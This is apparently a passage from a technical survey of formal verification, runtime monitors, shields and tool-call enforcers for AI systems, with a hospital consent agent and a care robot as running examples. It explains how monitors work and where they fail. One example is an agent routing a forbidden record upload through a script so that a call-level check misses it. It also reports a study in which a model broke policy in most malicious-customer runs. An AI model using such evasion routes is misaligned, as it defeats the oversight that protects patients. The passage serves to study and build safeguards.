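The calculation is fast and sound, but it fails to prove $y \leq 1.5$. The value 2 would require the patient to be one degree too warm and one degree too cold at the same time. The ranges for $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both correct, but they don't record that the two neurons depend on the same temperature.

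Linear bounds keep track of this. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the neurons satisfy

$$h_1 \leq \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad h_2 \leq \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

Adding these cancels $x$ and leaves $y \leq 1$, which proves the condition. Zonotopes serve the same purpose. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and moving along several directions, each scaled by a number between −1 and 1. Two neurons that share a direction change together.

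Linear bounds are also inexact. At exactly 37 °C, the upper bound on each neuron is 0.5, although the true value of both is 0. In a deep network, such errors feed into the next layer and can grow until the bounds are too loose to prove anything. A verifier can reduce these errors by splitting the input region or a neuron into two cases and recalculating the bounds for each. If we treat temperatures above and below 37 °C separately, even plain ranges are enough to prove the alarm's condition. The best current verifiers combine fast bounds with splitting.

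*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how quickly plain ranges can fail. A network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Plain ranges were enough to prove this for boxes covering up to 49% of that region, but were inconclusive from 64% upwards. For the whole region, they guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002. The bounds may have been too loose, or the network, which was 95% accurate, may actually violate the requirement; splitting into cases would settle which.

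### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers have compared network verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

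| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same classification | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice to the aircraft is appropriate | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000–680,000 | The plan breaks physical limits only slightly | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to the image don't change the answer | 0 | 36 | 9 |
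| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to the image don't change the answer | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In 2017, the ACAS Xu problems took between seconds and days to solve, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Vibecheck, the runner-up in that year's competition, was built in two months, largely by a language model through Claude Code.

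The difficulty of a verification problem depends on the size of the input region and the kind of network, as well as the number of parameters. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its input regions are small neighbourhoods of single images, and some vary only one pixel. Language models are transformers, and the competition's two vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them small to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly.

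Some language models with published weights have a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Researchers have so far verified parts of much smaller ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guaranteed bounds for individual attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Researchers often interpret a language model through a simpler stand-in network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the stand-in can differ from the original at each layer, for GPT-2 and several other small language models. They write that verifiers do not yet scale to the full network. They constructed a new region at each layer from sample inputs instead of passing one input region through all the layers, so the separate results don't combine into a proof about the model's final output.

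Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition catches some errors by including problems with known answers and by requiring a valid counterexample for each claimed violation. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which ranked highly, and one for the winner. They hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check, as proof assistants already do.

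### From paraphrases to deception

The sentence classifiers are the example most closely related to a rule of AI governance. Their designers point to EU legislation that requires chatbots to disclose, when asked, that they are not human. A chatbot can follow this rule only if it recognises the question, so one of the classifiers detects it. For each example question, the designers generated paraphrases and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. The input region is the smallest box that contains all these lists. The output condition is that the classifier classifies every point in the box as the question.

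A proof of this property covers only the classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A counterexample may be harmless, because some points in the box may correspond to no sentence. Even if the classifier recognises the question, the chatbot might still answer it falsely.

"Do not deceive" is harder still, because it gives neither an input region nor an output condition. The input region would have to contain every conversation in which the language model could deceive somebody. These conversations can't be listed one by one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces allows about $10^{470}$ texts of length 100. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that verification is therefore feasible only if a formula or similar device describes the set of inputs. A box around an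 example doesn't work well either, since adding the word "not" may change the input numbers only slightly but reverse the correct answer.

The output condition is an even bigger problem. Suppose the hospital's agent writes "I have sent the record." The sentence is true if the agent has sent the record and false if it hasn't, so no list of forbidden sentences can separate honest answers from deceptive ones. The condition would have to cover what happened in the world, what information the agent had and what the reader would conclude. If we trained a second network to detect deception and used its verdict as the output condition, the proof would show only that the second network never flags the agent's output, and we would need a reason to trust that network.

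### Limits in principle

Even when a rule has an input region and an output condition, mathematical results limit how well it can be checked. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, collects several of these results to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment in general. The results apply to different systems, and most do not apply to the language models in use today.

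Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. This means that a counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem of that kind. The reason is that a network can encode a logical puzzle. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$1 - \max(0,\, 1 - a - b - c)$$

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This represents "$a$ or $b$ or $c$", and a network can contain many such clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 would spoil the encoding, so a second output adds up $x - \max(0, 2x - 1)$ for every input $x$, which is zero only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether some input makes every clause 1 and the second output 0 has solved the puzzle. If P ≠ NP, as almost all computer scientists believe, no method does this quickly for every network. Many individual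 puzzles are easy all the same. VNN-COMP included 100 networks built in this way, with up to 100 inputs, and four verifiers solved them all.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a stronger result for transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position in the text draws on exactly one other position. Ordinary transformers take a weighted average over many. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. The memory needed can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. A fairly small transformer can count up to $2^{2^N}$, and the shortest text it accepts may be about that long. For $N = 10$ this is about $10^{308}$ symbols. The result also holds for numbers of limited precision, but it assumes no limit on the length of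 the text. A language model that can read only a fixed amount of text could never receive such a long input.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide certain properties for every program, however much time and memory it has. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. Agarwal applies it to alignment in Turing-complete architectures, which can carry out any computation if given unlimited memory. Agarwal states that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not Turing-complete, so the relevant obstacle for them is NP-hardness.

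Agarwal also argues that a verifier that is sound and fast must reject some aligned systems, because it can try only finitely many inputs. In the paper's example, a system outputs 1 when its input exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and counts as aligned if $\theta \leq 0.05$. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output everywhere except between those values, so tests elsewhere can't tell them apart. The argument holds for testing, but a network verifier also has the weights, and here it could read $\theta$ from them and compare it with 0.05. The argument doesn't establish the same limit for verifiers of the kind described above.

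In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; journal version 2021) argue that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will cause harm. Suppose one could. Given any program $T$, we could write a new program that first runs $T$ and then harms somebody. The new program causes harm exactly if $T$ eventually stops, so we could use the harm detector to decide whether $T$ stops, which no program can do for every $T$. They assume a superintelligence that can run any program, on inputs that may be as complex as the state of the world.

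The result rules out a detector that always gives the right answer, but not one that sometimes answers "unknown" and blocks the program to be safe. It also concerns only prediction, so a safeguard that can recognise the harmful step when it comes can let $T$ run and block that step without knowing in advance whether $T$ would stop.

### Networks built to be verified

All these results concern the worst case over a large class of systems. Großmann accepts that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Engineers can choose to deploy a system they know how to check. Similarly, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops, but a programmer can easily write a program that obviously does.

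The same function can be easier or harder to verify depending on how the network is written. Relusplitter rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing its outputs. Training can instead make verification easier, and Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained for this purpose. One classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would stay correctly classified under any change of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range in each pixel value. For a similar network trained and tested with changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Training for verifiability therefore lowers accuracy, and lowers it more when the input region is larger.

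Small control systems are more promising. Another VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters as safety certificates, much like the barrier certificate for the braking robot. The network includes a description of how the system moves, and the verifier must show that the certificate is an invariant and rules out unsafe states throughout a bounded state space. Such a proof covers whole trajectories, whereas a proof about an image classifier covers one answer at a time. The verifiers proved 6 of the 12 certificates and found counterexamples to the other 6. These systems have only two to six state variables, so the result is far from applying to a language model that handles patients' messages.

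### Letting the network choose anything

For large networks, engineers usually leave the network out of the proof. Their formal model allows the network to request any action at any moment, and they prove that the software around it still satisfies the constraint. Sharma's model of the chemotherapy software, for example, let the agent propose any dose at any time.

Suppose a language model now runs the hospital's agent. It may request that the agent send any record, whether or not the patient has consented. A small program, the gate, receives each request $a$ in the current state $s$ and passes on an action $g(s, a)$. If the request is to send a record and consent is *given*, the gate passes it on. If consent is *none* or *withdrawn*, it substitutes "do nothing". Let $J$ be the constraint that the agent is *sending* only while consent is *given*, and let $\Delta$ give the next state. The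 engineers have to prove

$$\forall s \;\; \forall a: \;\; J(s) \rightarrow J\big(\Delta(s, g(s, a))\big).$$

The proof takes two lines. If the gate forwards a request to send, consent is *given*, so $J$ holds afterwards. Any other action doesn't change consent or start sending, so it can't make $J$ false. As before, the patient's steps can't make $J$ false either, because the formal model doesn't allow withdrawal during sending.

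Since the formula covers every request $a$, the result holds whatever the network's weights are, including for a language model with a trillion parameters and for the model that replaces it. The complexity results don't prevent this, because nobody has to work out what the network will do.

This only works for rules that the gate can check. It can look up consent in the register but can't check whether a sentence is deceptive. As with OpenShell's supervisor, every action also has to go through the gate, including pasting a record into an email.

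Liveness properties also become harder to prove. If the proof allows the network to do anything, the network might never act, so the engineers can't prove that the agent eventually sends every queued record. They would have to assume that the network eventually outputs a request to send each record, or have other software send the record if it doesn't.

Finally, the gate needs a safe action to fall back on in every state it allows. Doing nothing is safe for the hospital's agent but not for a moving robot, which may be unable to stop in time if the gate blocks a command only at the last moment. When the care robot from the previous section is 1.5 metres from a person standing still, it can stop in time only if it is moving at no more than about 1.2 metres per second. The gate therefore has to block a command to go faster while the robot is still well away from the person.

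## Runtime monitoring: judging and correcting the run in progress

A runtime monitor judges only the run in progress, so it doesn't have to search millions of states or find an invariant. But it has to judge from what has happened so far, and for some rules that is never enough to reach a verdict.

### From a formula to a monitor

The gate in the previous section looked up consent in the register. Suppose a monitor instead receives only a stream of events: the patient gives or withdraws consent, and the agent queues a record, sends it or finishes. The monitor then has to remember whether consent is in force, and two states are enough for that:

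| Monitor's state | Patient gives consent | Patient withdraws consent | Agent sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in force (start) | Go to "in force" | Stay | Report a violation |
| In force | Stay | Go to "not in force" | Stay |

All other events leave the state unchanged. In the faulty run that the model checker found, the patient withdraws consent in the third move, which returns the monitor to "not in force". The agent sends the record in the fourth move, and the monitor reports a violation. An enforcer with the same two states would block that move.

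For a rule this small, engineers can write the monitor by hand. A program can also derive it from a formula, which in terms of events is

$$(\neg\textit{send} \;\mathbf{W}\; \textit{give}) \wedge \mathbf{G}\big(\textit{withdraw} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{send} \;\mathbf{W}\; \textit{give})\big).$$

There must be no sending until the patient gives consent, and the same ban starts again after every withdrawal. A technique called formula progression rewrites the formula after each event, so that it always states what the rest of the run has to satisfy:

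- At the start, the whole formula applies.
- When the patient gives consent, the first half is fulfilled and drops out.
- When the patient withdraws consent, the second half brings the ban back, which restores the original formula.
- If the agent sends while the ban applies, the formula becomes false.

Only two formulas other than "false" ever appear, and they are the monitor's two states. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) proves the technique correct, with all proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle.

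### Three verdicts

As long as the agent has broken no rule, the monitor can't say that it obeys the consent rule, because it may still break it tomorrow. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts. For a finite run $u$ and a formula $\varphi$, the verdict is

- **satisfied** if every infinite continuation of $u$ satisfies $\varphi$,
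- **violated** if no infinite continuation of $u$ satisfies $\varphi$,
- **not yet known** otherwise.

The first two verdicts are permanent, so the monitor can stop once it reaches one of them. For the consent rule, it can report "violated" but never "satisfied". The monitor for $\neg\textit{sending} \;\mathbf{W}\; \textit{given}$, the bad translation of the rule discussed earlier, reports "satisfied" as soon as the patient first consents and then has nothing left to check. Seeing this in a test would give an engineer good reason to recheck the formula.

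Bauer and colleagues build each monitor from two Büchi automata, the kind that model checkers use. One accepts the trajectories that satisfy the formula, and the other accepts those that violate it.

1. In each automaton, delete every position from which it can no longer accept any trajectory.
2. As events arrive, keep track of all the positions each automaton could be in.
3. If the first automaton has no position left, report "violated". If the second has none left, report "satisfied". Otherwise, report "not yet known".

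This gives each verdict as early as possible, which simple rewriting does not always do. Bauer and colleagues discuss the formula $\mathbf{G}(p \vee \mathbf{F}\,\textit{false})$, which means the same as $\mathbf{G}\,p$ because "false" can never come true. When $p$ fails, a program that only rewrites the formula is left with $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{false}$ and can wait forever for it to be satisfied. Step 1 removes such dead ends in advance.

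In the worst case, a formula of length $n$ needs a monitor with about $2^{2^n}$ states. Translating the formula into automata can cause one exponential increase, and tracking sets of positions can cause another. In practice, this rarely matters. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 formulas from a survey of real specifications. Of these, 54 could reach a verdict, and their state counts were in the same range as the formula lengths. The other 43 had a single state and could only report "not yet known".

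### Rules that a monitor can't judge

One of the hospital's two rules on withdrawals has the same problem. "Every withdrawal is eventually answered" is

$$\mathbf{G}(\textit{withdraw} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\textit{answer}).$$

As explained earlier, no finite run can violate this liveness property. No finite run can guarantee it either, since the hospital could ignore the next withdrawal forever. The monitor therefore always reports "not yet known".

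A formula is monitorable if, after every finite run, some finite continuation would still lead to a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated". All safety properties are monitorable. A liveness property is not monitorable if no finite run can establish that it is satisfied, as *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) proves. Here is how this works out for the hospital:

| Rule | Can the monitor report "satisfied"? | Can it report "violated"? | Monitorable? |
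|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends only with consent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every withdrawal is eventually answered | No | No | No |
| This particular withdrawal is eventually answered | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every withdrawal is answered within 72 hours | No | Yes | Yes |

For the 72-hour rule, the monitor starts a timer at each withdrawal and reports a violation if the timer runs out before the answer. It needs a clock signal, because if it ran only when the patient or the agent acted, it might report a missed deadline days late. Bauer and colleagues had already given a construction for timed formulas in *Monitoring of real-time properties* (2006). An answer after 73 hours doesn't change the verdict, so a hospital that wants to count its missed deadlines has to run a separate monitor for each withdrawal.

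A property is monitorable if a verdict always remains possible, even if the monitor never reaches one. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) list the formula $\mathbf{F}\,p \vee \mathbf{G}\,r$, which is monitorable but is neither a safety property nor a co-safety property (one whose every fulfilment shows after finitely many steps). In the hospital, this could be the rule that staff either answer a withdrawal at some point or keep the patient's record locked forever. If staff never answer, the monitor reports "not yet known" forever, whether they keep the record locked, which satisfies the rule, or unlock it, which violates the rule.

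The definition can also mislead engineers who apply it to a whole specification. If they join the consent rule and the "eventually answered" rule with "and", the combined formula is monitorable because a violation of the consent rule always remains possible, but the monitor still never detects an unanswered withdrawal. Engineers should therefore check whether each rule is monitorable separately.

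### What halting can enforce

A monitor that reports a violation at the fourth move is too late to protect the patient. An enforcer has to act before the record goes out, and the constraints it can enforce depend on the actions it can take.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered enforcers that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three parts:

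1. The enforcer sees one execution, so the rule must be one that it can judge from a single execution. This excludes the rule that patients who differ only in ethnicity get the same priority.
2. The enforcer has no information about the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the enforcer can't let it pass in the hope that a later step will repair it, since the program might stop first.
3. If the enforcer rejects an execution, it must do so after finitely many steps.

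Every rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, but not every safety property meets them. The 72-hour rule, for example, is a safety property, but terminating the hospital's software at hour 71 doesn't get the patient an answer. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin et al., 2012) refined the theory by distinguishing actions that an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

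Schneider also pointed out that an enforcer for a stricter rule enforces the original one. Even an enforcer that allows nothing enforces every safety property that an idle system satisfies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), require that the actions an enforcer lets through always obey the rule. They exclude overly strict enforcers with a second requirement, transparency, which says that a run that already obeys the rule must get through unchanged.

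### What inserting and suppressing actions adds

Ligatti and colleagues then studied enforcers that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. Suppose the hospital requires that after sending a record, the agent eventually enters the transfer in a disclosure log. When the agent tries to send a record, an enforcer that can only halt must either allow it, and risk the agent crashing before it makes the entry, or halt the agent, and perhaps stop a run that would have obeyed the rule.

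An enforcer that can suppress and insert actions holds the record back until the agent asks to make the log entry, then releases both. If the request never comes, the record never leaves the hospital. Ligatti and colleagues proved that such enforcers can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal" property. Under such a property, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. In this example, a beginning is valid when every record sent has a log entry. Infinite renewal properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties and some that are neither.

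Holding an action back works only if the agent can continue without its result. Suppose the enforcer holds back a record meant for a clinic until the agent writes a log entry. If the entry must contain the clinic's receipt number, the agent can't write it until the clinic receives the record, so neither step can happen.

Inserting actions also makes the 72-hour rule enforceable. If nobody has answered by hour 71, the enforcer sends the patient a confirmation. Meeting the deadline also satisfies the weaker rule "every withdrawal is eventually answered", so an enforcer can guarantee a rule that no monitor could judge, provided that the confirmation arrives and the hospital accepts an automatic message as an answer.

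*Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* applies the same idea to industrial controllers that an attacker may have taken over. The enforcer suppresses wrong commands and issues commands itself when the controller fails to issue correct ones.

### Shields

An enforcer can usually pause software while it decides, but it can't pause physical processes. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that most enforcers intervene only when the next step would break the rule, which may be too late for a machine that learns by trial and error. A shield intervenes earlier, blocking any action that could lead to a state from which compliance can no longer be guaranteed.

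For example, a care robot drives along a corridor towards a person. We divide the corridor into cells and write $(d, v)$ for the state with $d$ free cells between them and a robot speed of $v$ cells per turn, from 0 to 3. Each turn, the robot slows down by one, keeps its speed or speeds up by one, and then moves at the new speed. The person may then step one cell towards the robot if a cell is free. The robot must never drive into the person, so it must never move more cells than are free.

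The calculation works backwards from the collision:

1. Mark every state in which all commands cause a collision at once. At speed 2, the robot moves at least 1 cell, so we mark (0, 2). At speed 3, it moves at least 2 cells, so we mark (0, 3) and (1, 3).
2. Mark every state in which each command causes a collision or could lead to a marked state. In (2, 3), slowing down uses up both free cells and leads to (0, 2). In (3, 3), slowing down leaves one free cell, and if the person steps into it, the state is again (0, 2). Keeping the speed is no better in either case, so we mark both states.
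3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new. Here the next round marks nothing.

The unmarked states are the ones with enough room:

| Speed | Free cells needed |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 |

Suppose the robot has speed 2 and 7 free cells. If it speeds up, it moves 3 cells and has 4 left, but the person can reduce that to 3, which is too few for speed 3, so the shield blocks the command. With 8 free cells, the shield would allow it. An enforcer that checked only the next move would let the robot speed up in both cases. The robot could later reach (0, 2), with no free cells and speed 2, where every available command causes a collision.

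Könighofer and colleagues describe this calculation as a game between the robot and its environment, in which the shield is the most permissive strategy that always wins. A "post-shield" replaces an unsafe command after the agent has chosen it, and a "pre-shield" offers the agent only safe commands. Either kind can protect the system during and after training.

The method runs into state explosion because it has to compute and store the safe actions for every reachable state. One alternative is to analyse only the next few steps while the system runs. The computing time for this has no guaranteed upper limit, so Könighofer and colleagues consider it suitable only where the agent can wait without causing harm. Another is to look ahead a fixed number of steps, which Giacobbe and colleagues did for 43 safety properties in 31 Atari games. For continuous motion, no algorithm can compute the most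 permissive enforcer in every case, so engineers use stricter ones.

A shield also depends on the environment behaving as the model predicts. If the person in the corridor takes two steps in a turn, 4 free cells are no longer enough at speed 3. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents shields that can adapt during the run when the specification changes or part of the machine fails, and that also cover rules beyond safety properties.

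### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, uses two controllers. One performs well but is too complicated to verify, for example because it contains a neural network. The other is simple and verified. A small decision program leaves the first in control as long as the second could still take over safely, so the complicated controller does not need to be analysed.

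For the braking robot from the section on theorem proving, the simple controller just brakes, and from 1 metre per second it needs 1 metre to stop. The decision program can't wait until exactly 1 metre is left, because it checks only at intervals and the other controller may accelerate in between. If it checks every $T$ seconds and the robot can accelerate by at most $A$, the complicated controller may keep control only if

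$$d \;\geq\; vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2a}.$$

The first two terms are the distance the robot can cover before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from the highest speed it can reach by then. With $T = 0.1$, $A = 0.5$ and the same brakes as before ($a = 0.5$), the robot could move about 0.10 metres and would then need about 1.10 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to happen while the person is about 1.21 metres away. Checking less often increases this distance.

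The proof covers the simple controller and the decision program, so engineers can replace the complicated controller without repeating it.

### ModelPlex: checking that the formal model still fits

All of this assumes that the robot and the person behave as the formal model says. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, checks this assumption during the run. It starts from a verified model and derives a condition on two successive measurements that is true only if the model has a run leading from the first to the second. A theorem prover carries out the derivation, so the monitor comes with a proof of correctness.

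In the model of the braking robot, the person stands still. If the robot brakes from 1 metre per second, the distance between them should shrink by about 10 centimetres in the first tenth of a second. If the sensors measure a drop of 20 centimetres, no run of the model matches, probably because the person is walking towards the robot. The monitor reports the mismatch and the robot switches to its fallback. Since sensors are never exact, the model has to allow for some measurement error, or the robot would keep stopping for no reason.

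The hospital could use the same idea. Its proofs assume that patients can't withdraw consent while the agent is sending. If a monitor detects such a withdrawal, the proofs don't cover that run, even if the agent has followed its program exactly.

But the proof of the fallback relies on the same model. Once the person starts walking, the calculation that 1 metre is enough to stop no longer holds. Braking is probably still the best action, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Könighofer and colleagues describe a different method, by Fulton and Platzer. While the environment fits the model, a learning agent may take only actions that a verified strategy allows. When the environment stops fitting the model, the agent may also choose other actions, some possibly unsafe, and a reward for getting closer to states the model covers can guide it back.

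### SLEEC@run.time: enforcing ethical rules on a care robot

De Sanctis and colleagues built an enforcer called SLEEC@run.time for the care robot whose rules and ethics state space appeared earlier. It runs outside the robot's own control software, in a loop:

1. A monitor reads the robot's sensors and turns the data into conditions. For example, a room temperature of 26 °C or more becomes "the room is too warm".
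2. An enforcer evaluates the rules for these conditions and returns the obligations that apply. The rules are an executable formal model, which engineers can replace while the robot is running.
3. An executor translates the obligations into tasks, such as closing the door or alerting a nurse. The robot carries them out before anything else it had planned.

Three of the nine rules cover the start of a training session, two cover the training itself, two cover mealtimes, one covers requests for food at other times, and one covers requests for a patient's data. Some rules set deadlines. For example, if a patient is asleep at mealtime, the robot should gently wake them within five minutes or, failing that, alert a nurse.

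To test the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 situations by giving random values to the conditions. The enforcer returned the expected obligations in all 750, and they conclude that it is effective at enforcing ethical principles. The test shows only that the software applies the rules correctly when it receives correct conditions, because they derived the expected obligations from the same rules and simulated both the robot's perception and its actions. It doesn't show that a robot would recognise that a patient is asleep, or that waking the patient is right.

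The delay from a change in conditions to the arrival of the obligation averaged 76.1 milliseconds, and the longest was 104. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels less than 8 centimetres during the average delay, and the delay hardly matters for rules about meals and greetings. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds on average, and communication between the programs and other processing took the rest.

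De Sanctis and colleagues also generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 60 rules and 20 clauses per rule. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. It stayed below 300 milliseconds for about half of the sets and averaged 3 milliseconds for sets about as large as the robot's own.

The trial on a real robot was much smaller and covered only the rule for when a patient stops exercising. The robot, a humanoid called ARI, carried out the right obligation in each situation. The prototype didn't implement time limits, although this rule tells the robot to wait a minute before showing the next exercise. So far, the evidence for the deadlines comes only from the formal model and the simulated tests.

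### When stopping does harm

Many enforcers fall back on stopping, which can be dangerous. A robot that freezes while helping a patient out of bed may let them fall, and a hospital agent that withholds a record may leave an emergency doctor without the patient's allergy list. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an enforcer can't halt the environment, so even doing nothing has consequences.

A safe fallback exists if there is a set of states $W$ that contains the current state, contains no forbidden state, and satisfies

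$$\forall s \in W \;\; \exists a \;\; \forall e: \;\; \Delta(s, a, e) \in W.$$

In every state of the set $W$, the enforcer has some action that keeps the system in $W$ however the environment responds. The unmarked states in the corridor form such a set. For a robot at speed 0 or 1, the fallback is to stand still in the next turn. At speed 3, the robot needs several turns to slow down, so the fallback is a plan rather than a single action.

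The forbidden states must include those in which stopping causes harm. In the corridor model, standing still is always safe because the only rule is not to drive into anyone, so the robot could block a nurse running to an emergency and the shield would not move it. If the hospital adds a rule that the robot must clear the corridor within ten seconds of an alarm, the model needs a timer, and standing still is no longer safe in some states.

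Adding such duties can also leave the agent with no safe action. Suppose the hospital requires its agent to send a patient's allergies to an emergency clinic within ten minutes of a request, but also forbids sending anything without consent. If the patient is unconscious and never gave consent, the agent has to break one of the two rules. No enforcer can solve this, because the conflict is in the specification. A solver can find such conflicts before anyone builds the agent, but the hospital has to decide which rule takes priority.

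There also has to be enough time to carry out the fallback. De Sanctis and colleagues note that a robot can safely change its behaviour only from an operationally stable state, which it may need a moment to reach. The calculation should include that delay, just as it included the interval between checks for Simplex. If the fallback is to alert a nurse, the formal model should include how long the nurse takes to arrive and what the robot does until then.

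## Monitors for agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model acts by writing text. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. An enforcer can check the call while the model is writing it, or after it is complete but before the tool runs. It can also check the running tool when it opens files or contacts the network.

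### One call in three positions

Suppose the hospital's agent has two tools. `send_record` sends a patient's record to a clinic, and `run_command` runs any command on the agent's computer. Patient 17 has withdrawn consent. The agent reads an email asking for this patient's record, and the language model writes `send_record(17, clinic-north)`.

Many enforcers check a call after the language model has written it and before it runs. At that point the enforcer has the tool's name, the arguments and a record of all earlier calls and results, and it can look up patient 17 in the consent register. It blocks the call and returns an explanation, which the language model receives before its next attempt. This works with any language model, including one that the hospital can only reach over the internet. But the agent could write a script that reads the record and uploads it, and then call `run_command("python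 report.py")`. Neither the patient nor the clinic appears in these arguments, and no program can work out in advance what every possible script will do.

An enforcer in the generation process has the same information but can intervene while the language model is writing. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each one from a list of probabilities. If `send_record(17, clinic-north)` breaks a rule, the enforcer deletes its tokens, and the model writes a different call from the same point. MENTOR, the system by Anand and colleagues that translates company manuals into temporal logic, can also rule out the tokens of forbidden calls and make calls that advance the task more likely. This requires the token probabilities, which companies that sell access to language models don't fully reveal. The script is just as opaque to an enforcer in the generation process.

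At the operating-system level, the enforcer runs the command in isolation and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. It detects that `report.py` opens patient 17's record and then tries to contact the clinic, and it blocks the upload no matter how the agent wrote the script. But system calls refer to files and addresses, not patients and consent, so whenever a patient withdraws consent, the hospital would have to label that patient's file as barred from leaving.

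### AGENT-C: checking the call as the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, which enforces rules during generation. A rule can require one tool call to come before or after another, or restrict the arguments of every call to a given tool. For example, an online shop's agent may look up an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Earlier calls may not show who owns an order, so AGENT-C looks this up through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply.

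For each call, AGENT-C does the following:

1. It waits until the language model has written the tool's name and all arguments, and checks that the arguments have the right types.
2. It looks up the data that the rules mention, such as the patient's consent.
3. It writes the run so far, including the new call, as a formula $T$ and the rules as a formula $\Psi$, and asks the solver Z3 whether $T \wedge \Psi$ has a solution.
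4. If there is a solution, some continuation of the run satisfies all the rules, and the call goes ahead. Otherwise AGENT-C discards the call and the language model tries again.

If Z3 times out, AGENT-C also discards the call, so an inconclusive check can't allow a violation. When the agent is about to finish, AGENT-C adds an end marker to the run and checks again. This second check detects obligations the agent never met, but AGENT-C can then only report an error.

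Kamath and colleagues assume that no other program changes the tools' data in the meantime. The hospital can't assume this about its register, because a patient may withdraw consent between the check and the sending. The hospital's original agent went wrong in this way.

They tested AGENT-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They compared it with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether a call follows a written policy, and with AgentSpec, an earlier enforcer. An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, conditions and a response, and the rule can't refer to the tools' data. These are results for the 115 retail tasks:

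| Agent | Followed the policy | Completed the task and followed the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with AGENT-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with AGENT-C | 100% | 80.5% |

On the 50 airline tasks, Claude's task success rose less, from 42.0% to 43.5%, and Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec than with AGENT-C. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks with a malicious customer. Without a monitor, Claude broke the policy in about three quarters of the runs and carried out the harmful request in 29%, but with AGENT-C it did neither.

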